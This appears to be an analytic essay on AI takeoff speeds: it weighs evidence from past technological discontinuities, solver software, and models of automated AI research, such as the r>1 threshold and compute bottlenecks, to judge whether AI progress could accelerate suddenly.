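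A sudden jump in AI capability after a pause would be hard for society to absorb, but it would only bring AI to where it would have been without the pause. Capability would rise above the old trend only if the pause somehow increased the total progress made by the time it ended.

The rebound would probably be smaller than in this example. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger training runs. Software progress might slow too. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to methods that help more at larger scales, and such methods would be harder to discover and test while training runs stayed small. If software efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, the rebound after two years would be 36-fold instead of 144-fold.

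Software progress would not necessarily stop, however. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and suggested better data as the most likely reason. Limiting software research alone may not work well either, because developers would get more out of existing methods by using larger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats methods that help more at scale as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms will fail if computing power can still grow.

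### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

The dispute over sudden AI progress predates modern language models. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world gradually, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a much more abrupt change.

Paul Christiano defended a version of the gradual view in a 2018 essay. He expects that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has a large effect on the economy. His test of this view is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

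Christiano argues from the history of software that enormous breakthroughs have usually come before a problem mattered to many people. Once a problem is valuable, many teams compete to solve it and quickly make the easiest improvements. To make a hundredfold jump, one team would have to find something all its rivals had missed. Startups sometimes beat much larger companies, but Christiano thinks such sudden successes account for a very small share of technological progress.

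In a discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that small changes in technology can have very large effects. An early version of a system might contain 95 percent of the ideas in the final one and have almost none of its impact. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He thought it added little to existing AI techniques, but it broke the trend in Go performance.

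His other examples include Bitcoin and nuclear reactors. No earlier digital currency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. An hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor started, it was just short of sustaining a reaction but still almost useless as a source of power.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses nuclear fission as an example. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.99 times as large as the one before, about 0.004 percent of the original number remain after 1,000 generations. If each generation is instead 1.01 times as large, the number grows about 21,000-fold. A 2 percent increase in this ratio therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows rapidly.

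Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution suggests for AI. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano thinks the technological gap is so large because evolution did not select for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers deliberately make their systems more useful. Yudkowsky answers that evolution still found a small change that produced ability in many fields at once, so AI developers might find one too. AI Impacts suggests that language and shared knowledge may explain much of human success. If so, the improvement in individual brains may have been less dramatic than human achievements suggest.

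### Byrnes's case for an undiscovered kind of AI

Byrnes thinks researchers have yet to discover a far more efficient kind of AI. His main evidence is the human brain, whose design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

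He guesses that an AI with this core could reach human level, learning from scratch, on about one consumer graphics processor. He expects it to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. Once the new AI did anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research might make it far more capable than people in almost every field. He thinks going from apparent irrelevance to that point would take no more than about two years.

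Byrnes admits that technologies with very high profit potential seldom have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026, but only after it had gone unproved for more than 160 years.

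The brain could also be a source of software overhang. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, they will find many of the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. Researchers stuck on a technical problem could then look up how the brain solves it.

He sees the history of language models as weak support for his view. After a few major ideas, researchers improved the core learning methods less than tenfold in about eight years. They may have quickly come close to the limit of that approach, and they could come close to the limit of a new approach soon after its discovery. However, the small gain suggests that the core methods of current language models have little room for improvement, which makes a sudden jump within the present approach less likely.

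AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple and valuable things, yet large jumps are rare. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* adds that developers could probably combine a new kind of AI with existing language models, which would make the transition smoother. Byrnes's forecast also depends on language models never reaching the abilities he describes. He says he believes this but does not argue for it. His estimate of the computation needed relies on disputed theories of what the brain computes.

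### What the solver record supports

Chess engines and SAT solvers fit Christiano's argument well, since under regular competition they improved fairly steadily, with few large jumps.

Commercial demand alone was not enough to make vendors of linear and mixed-integer programming software find and use the available gains. Airlines and manufacturers had paid for this software for years while large gains remained, including a 100-fold speedup on United Airlines' fleet model that relied on an idea from 1954. A few established products dominated that market, whereas AI has several strong competitors and many public benchmarks. But AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so their rivals may leave some gains unused.

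The record also supports Yudkowsky's distinction between progress in a technology and progress in its effects. In the solver study by Koch and colleagues, most of the benchmark problems went from unsolvable within a day to solvable in under two minutes on average. A company that has to plan tomorrow's deliveries overnight benefits little when the solving time falls from a month to two days, but greatly when it falls below a few hours. But each of these gains was limited to one type of problem, so they are weak evidence for a change that would improve performance across most human work.

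Karmarkar's method is the closest parallel to the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects. It solved some large problems much faster in a field that many people considered finished, but it also prompted large improvements in the older simplex method. If the same happened in AI, improvements in language models would reduce the new approach's lead. No single advance in the solver record made software a thousand times faster across a broad set of practical problems.

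### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in fields from shipbuilding to chess. The researchers collected developments that might have caused a jump, chose ways to measure progress and estimated the earlier trend. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump was equal to.

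Suppose a machine could process 600 units five years ago and its capacity had been growing by two units a year. A new machine now handles 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts counts jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it convincing.

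Of the 38 trends in the survey, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Ten events caused robust jumps of over a century. Nuclear weapons, for example, caused a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

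The trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each. At that rate, a given measure of technology would have about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in a decade. This is only a starting point for a forecast, since some of the trends cover thousands of years with little data.

Neither of the AI trends in the survey, image recognition and chess, had a ten-year jump. AlexNet's success in image recognition in 2012 did not qualify, although only two earlier years of contest results were available for comparison. The largest jump in chess was a four-year jump in 2008, which AI Impacts attributes partly to hardware. The Swedish organization that compiled the ratings moved some programs to a faster computer around the time it added a strong new program, Rybka 3.

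A jump can also mark the start of a faster trend. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the old trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterward it rose by 129 miles per hour a year. Forecasters who treat such a jump as a one-time gain will underestimate the progress that follows.

### Converting software jumps into years

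For software that improves by a constant factor each year, the conversion is:

years of earlier progress = log(jump factor) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

Bixby multiplied the speedups from successive CPLEX releases between 1991 and 2007 and found that MIP solving had become 29,530 times faster. Without the 1998 release, which brought a tenfold speedup, the gain is about 2,950-fold over the other 15 years, or 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the 1998 release brought log(10) ÷ log(1.7) = 4.3 years of progress. If the previous version had come out a year earlier, AI Impacts' method would give a discontinuity of 3.3 years. A release would have needed a speedup of about 200-fold to bring ten years of progress.

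The 1998 release counts as about four years of progress or 18, depending on how earlier progress is measured. The four-year estimate is more consistent, because the tenfold gain attributed to that release comes from comparing successive releases, and time limits lower the total found by comparing the first and last versions directly. That direct comparison gave a total gain of only 67.9-fold. If the 1998 release contributed tenfold, the other releases averaged just 1.14-fold a year, which gives the 18-year figure.

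The table applies the same conversion to AI, before subtracting the time since the last measurement:

| Yearly software gain | Source of the rate | Years of progress in a tenfold jump | Jump equal to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Small language models, including better data, 2019–2025 | 5.1 | 91-fold |
| 3-fold | Running costs of open-weight models | 2.1 | 59,000-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 1.0 | 10 billion-fold |
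| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 0.6 | 10¹⁷-fold |

By Epoch AI's best guess, an efficiency gain as large as the one from CPLEX's 1998 release would bring one year of progress. At that rate, a ten-year jump is almost impossible, because a single advance would have to make a program 10 billion times more efficient, and no program is likely to have that much room for improvement.

How large a jump appears depends partly on the unit used to measure it. The kind of AI that Byrnes describes would need a thousandth of the computation used in the largest training runs of 2022. If those runs have grown fourfold a year since then, it would need about 256,000 times less computation than the largest runs of 2026. That saving equals only 5.4 years of progress if efficiency improves tenfold a year, but 11.3 years if it improves threefold. The saving would be enormous in either case, and these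 figures don't count the new system's greater ability. Forecasters should therefore report the size of a jump as well as the number of years it represents.

### Jumps in efficiency and jumps in capability

If better software has the same effect as extra training computation, a tenfold gain in efficiency would bring about seven months of progress at the leading models' pace after April 2024. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times as much training computation adds about 0.39 points, and those models were improving by 0.69 points a year.

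Scores on a particular test, however, can rise very quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

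A threshold can turn a steady improvement into a steep rise like this. Suppose a task requires 50 correct decisions in a row, and any mistake means failure. If an AI system's error rate halves every two months, its chance of success changes as follows:

| Months | Error rate per decision | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 53% |
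| 8 | 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate falls at a constant pace, but the system goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding in eight months. This example does not reproduce ARC-AGI-3's scoring. We can't tell from the actual scores whether the underlying ability improved steadily, and developers may have worked specifically on this kind of task.

The software around a model can also change its test score. With a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, almost 30 points more than with the standard setup. A user who made that change would see a large jump in performance without any new training.

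Forecasters can sometimes anticipate a sudden jump by tracking the quantity that has to reach a threshold first. Airplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough without stopping. In 1919 a modified bomber made the first nonstop crossing, and AI Impacts counts its speed as 351 years of progress over ships. A forecaster could have seen this jump coming by following the range of airplanes, but not by following record crossing times alone.

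## What changes when AI systems do the software research

In the Stockfish example, a tenfold rise in testing kept progress above its old rate for about two years. If AI systems could do the research themselves, effort could rise far more, because a company can add researchers by starting more copies of a program. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which raises its research labor 900-fold. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, progress would at first be about 14 times as fast (900^0.392), and efficiency would rise about 270-fold (900^0.825) before growth returned to its old rate.

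Those figures are based on research labor staying constant from then on, but it would keep growing, because more efficient software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips.

### The threshold at r = 1

In the Jones equation, the growth rate of efficiency A is θ × A^(−β) × I^λ. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of copies, so research input I is proportional to A. Substituting A for I gives:

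growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × A^λ = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the example of an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Each time its efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The first doubling takes two papers. If the next two take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Continuing that pattern would bring infinite efficiency after eight months, so the pattern has to break at some point.

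More generally, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to the published central estimates of r, with λ set to 0.3 (the middle value in Davidson and Houlden's model) and an assumed one month for the first doubling.

| Source of the estimate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
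| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 5% longer | 12.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 2% shorter | 9.3 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 6% shorter | 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 7% shorter | 7.3 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 9% shorter | 6.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 14% shorter | 5.6 |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters greatly in the long run, but much less for the first thousandfold gain. That gain arrives only about twice as fast under the highest estimate of r as under the lowest. The length of the first doubling, which r does not determine, matters at least as much.

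The feedback depends on how much compute AI systems need to run, but the estimates for vision and language models measure how much compute they need for training. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. The value of r that applies to the feedback could therefore be as little as half the published one.

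### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson consider AI that can do all the work of a remote employee at a leading AI company, and they hold the number of chips constant. They expect that a company able to train such a system could soon run millions of copies. But the first version might be slow. If it needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Their rough guess is that the doubling time for AI software might fall from about six months to one or two.

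To estimate r, they combine the figures for individual fields with one for algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family improved by 28 percent a year on the largest problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but the same shortcut made Stockfish's r almost three times too high.

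Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate to roughly 1 to 4 to account for new abilities and for improvements made after pretraining. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers could no longer count on ever-larger computers. Although that range includes values below and above the threshold, they call a self-sustaining acceleration "at least decently likely".

Training time could also slow the feedback, since a new leading model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better.

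### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden ask how large and how fast the acceleration would be. They start from the estimate of r for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
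| Researchers no longer get larger machines that suit new methods | 1.7 |
| Developers use up some easy gains before full automation | 1.2 |

Every adjustment involves judgment, and the result is sensitive to each one. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, for instance, the result would be about 0.6. The simulation accounts for this uncertainty by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

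It also needs a limit on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸ operations to train, and that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold gain, though their range runs from 100-fold to a millionfold. They also see ways to improve on human learning, because people see little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and cannot copy knowledge directly from one another. They guess that these and other improvements are worth another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

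The total slack is then 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Even the low end is more than 30 times the largest total gain in Bixby's tests of MIP software. Nobody has measured most of the factors behind the total, and Davidson and Houlden call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined. Software accounts for half of that gain in the simulation, so making three years of progress through software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent rate. In a version where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 percent, partly because that version starts with a higher r and more slack.

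With every parameter in the equations at its middle value, the initial surge in labor accounts for the fast first year, and the feedback adds nothing overall. Full automation at first makes software progress eight times as fast, cutting the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. As the software approaches its limit, r declines, dropping below 1 after eight doublings. By then progress is only about a sixth faster than it was just after automation, and it slows from there. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 if the eightfold speedup had stayed constant.

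The eightfold figure is a guess based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much full automation would speed up AI progress, their answers averaged fivefold. When they estimated the separate sources of the speedup, their answers implied 14-fold.

### More researchers or better ones

In the Jones equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

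His model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough. If AI needs less and less computing power for some tasks but people still have to do the rest, the human tasks slow the research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

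Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. The first estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and its 95 percent interval is 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading that percentage as a probability, because the inputs are noisy and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

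### Whether experiments would hold back AI researchers

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor L and computing power C have equal weight, a standard formula is:

research input = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

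When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table gives the rise in research input when labor grows and computing power does not:

| σ | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 240 |

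If σ is 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double research input, so progress eventually slows even if r is well above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. Past data may not have settled the value of σ because small changes in the mix of labor and computing power have almost the same effect whatever σ is, as in the column for twice the labor.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means that computing power and researchers replace each other easily, with a σ of about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count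 such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimate σ at about 0. The data cover only four companies, and the figures for research computing are partly guesses.

Researchers' estimates suggest that computing power matters less than company budgets imply. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers said a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by about 40 percent. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, based on spending. With that weight and a σ of 1, the same cut would reduce research input by 78 percent.

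The dispute is largely about how big a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth as much computation. But if developers use better software to build more powerful models, and have to test new methods on models nearly as powerful, each test still takes as large a share of their chips as before.

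The history of language models supports both views. The Muon optimizer carried over from very small models to much larger ones, but researchers relying on small experiments could easily have undervalued the changes that brought the largest gains, because the benefits of those changes depend on scale.

### What AI systems have found in mature software

SAT solvers offer a direct test, because people have competed to improve them for decades. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which Anthropic's Claude models plan and write changes to a whole solver. SATLUTION started with five strong programs from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each of 70 cycles, it changed the code, checked the new solver's answers and timed the solver on the competition's 400 problems.

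Yu and colleagues then tested the new solvers on the 2025 competition problems, which had not been used to develop them. The best one solved 347 of 400 problems, compared with 334 for the human-written winner on the same computers, leaving 20 percent fewer unsolved. The runner-up, a nearly unchanged program from 2024, solved 331. By this count, SATLUTION's lead over the winner was about four times as large as the winner's lead over the year-old program.

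The gain still came from refining existing programs. Progress was fastest in the first 5 to 10 cycles, when the system combined the strengths of its starting programs, and then slowed. Most later changes tuned existing techniques, for example by adjusting how much effort the solver spends on shortening its clauses. The system also relied on people, who wrote its rules and answer checker and steered its strategy in later stages. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers.

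SATLUTION used about $1,900 worth of AI models and 90,000 processor-hours of testing, which Yu and colleagues value at $9,000 to $13,500. Testing therefore made up more than 80 percent of the computing bill, so at these prices, free AI models would save less than a fifth of it, although better models could also reduce the number of wasted tests.

Google's AlphaEvolve works on smaller pieces of code. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the best correct versions to build on in the next round. The paper applies this method to code that processes encrypted data on Google's TPU chips.

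AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. For two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers, it needs 48 multiplications, 2 percent fewer than the 49 in Strassen's method. Applying the new method repeatedly to multiply two 4096-by-4096 matrices would take about 12 percent fewer multiplications, before counting any extra additions.

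In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported a lower upper limit on how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for such limits, and testing each version took about five hours on one GPU. The improvement must have been tiny, since the best known exponent was still about 2.37 before OpenAI's November result.

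The AI agents in the NanoGPT optimizer contest made a similarly small gain of 2 percent, while the larger gain in factoring RSA-260 came from moving a program to graphics processors. So far, AI systems have found modest practical gains in software that people had already tuned heavily, and larger ones in programs that did not yet use the available hardware. These results don't show how much more efficient the software could become, because a search that makes small changes to existing code could miss a very different method.

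### How much AI has sped up AI research

At AI companies, code output has risen much more than the pace of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years earlier, and that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adopts.

METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and staff interviews. Globaia, a website summarizing the findings, reports that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause.

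Diminishing returns could explain much of the gap between code and progress. With Stockfish's λ, an eightfold rise in research input makes progress only 2.3 times as fast. But code is a poor measure of research input, and some of the extra code may have little value.

The speedup at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping human researchers, so it does not yet show what happens when AI replaces them. METR found that AI could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life".

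OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

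### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Faster progress at one company can't settle whether r is above 1, because its staff, AI tools and computing power all change together. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists observations that would help separate their effects. If progress kept accelerating after growth in the chip supply slowed, labor would be a more likely cause than computing power. Major advances from universities with only a few GPUs would suggest that research needs little computing power.

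Randomized trials, such as the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, would give clearer answers, and Whitfill and Wu plan to use them to measure σ. With AI agents, an experimenter could give some teams 100 times as many researchers as others but the same computing power for tests, which would be impractical with people. Under the formula for research input with equal weights, that input would double if σ is 0.5 and rise tenfold if σ is 1. Even a noisy experiment could detect a difference that large.

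A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* objects that research by people, or by AI systems that resemble them, may reveal little about a later stage, when more advanced systems might learn far more from each experiment or develop theories that would take people centuries. Both r and σ could then rise after the trials had ended. The post's author replies that the first automated researchers will probably work much as people do, so low returns at that stage would still make a runaway acceleration less likely.
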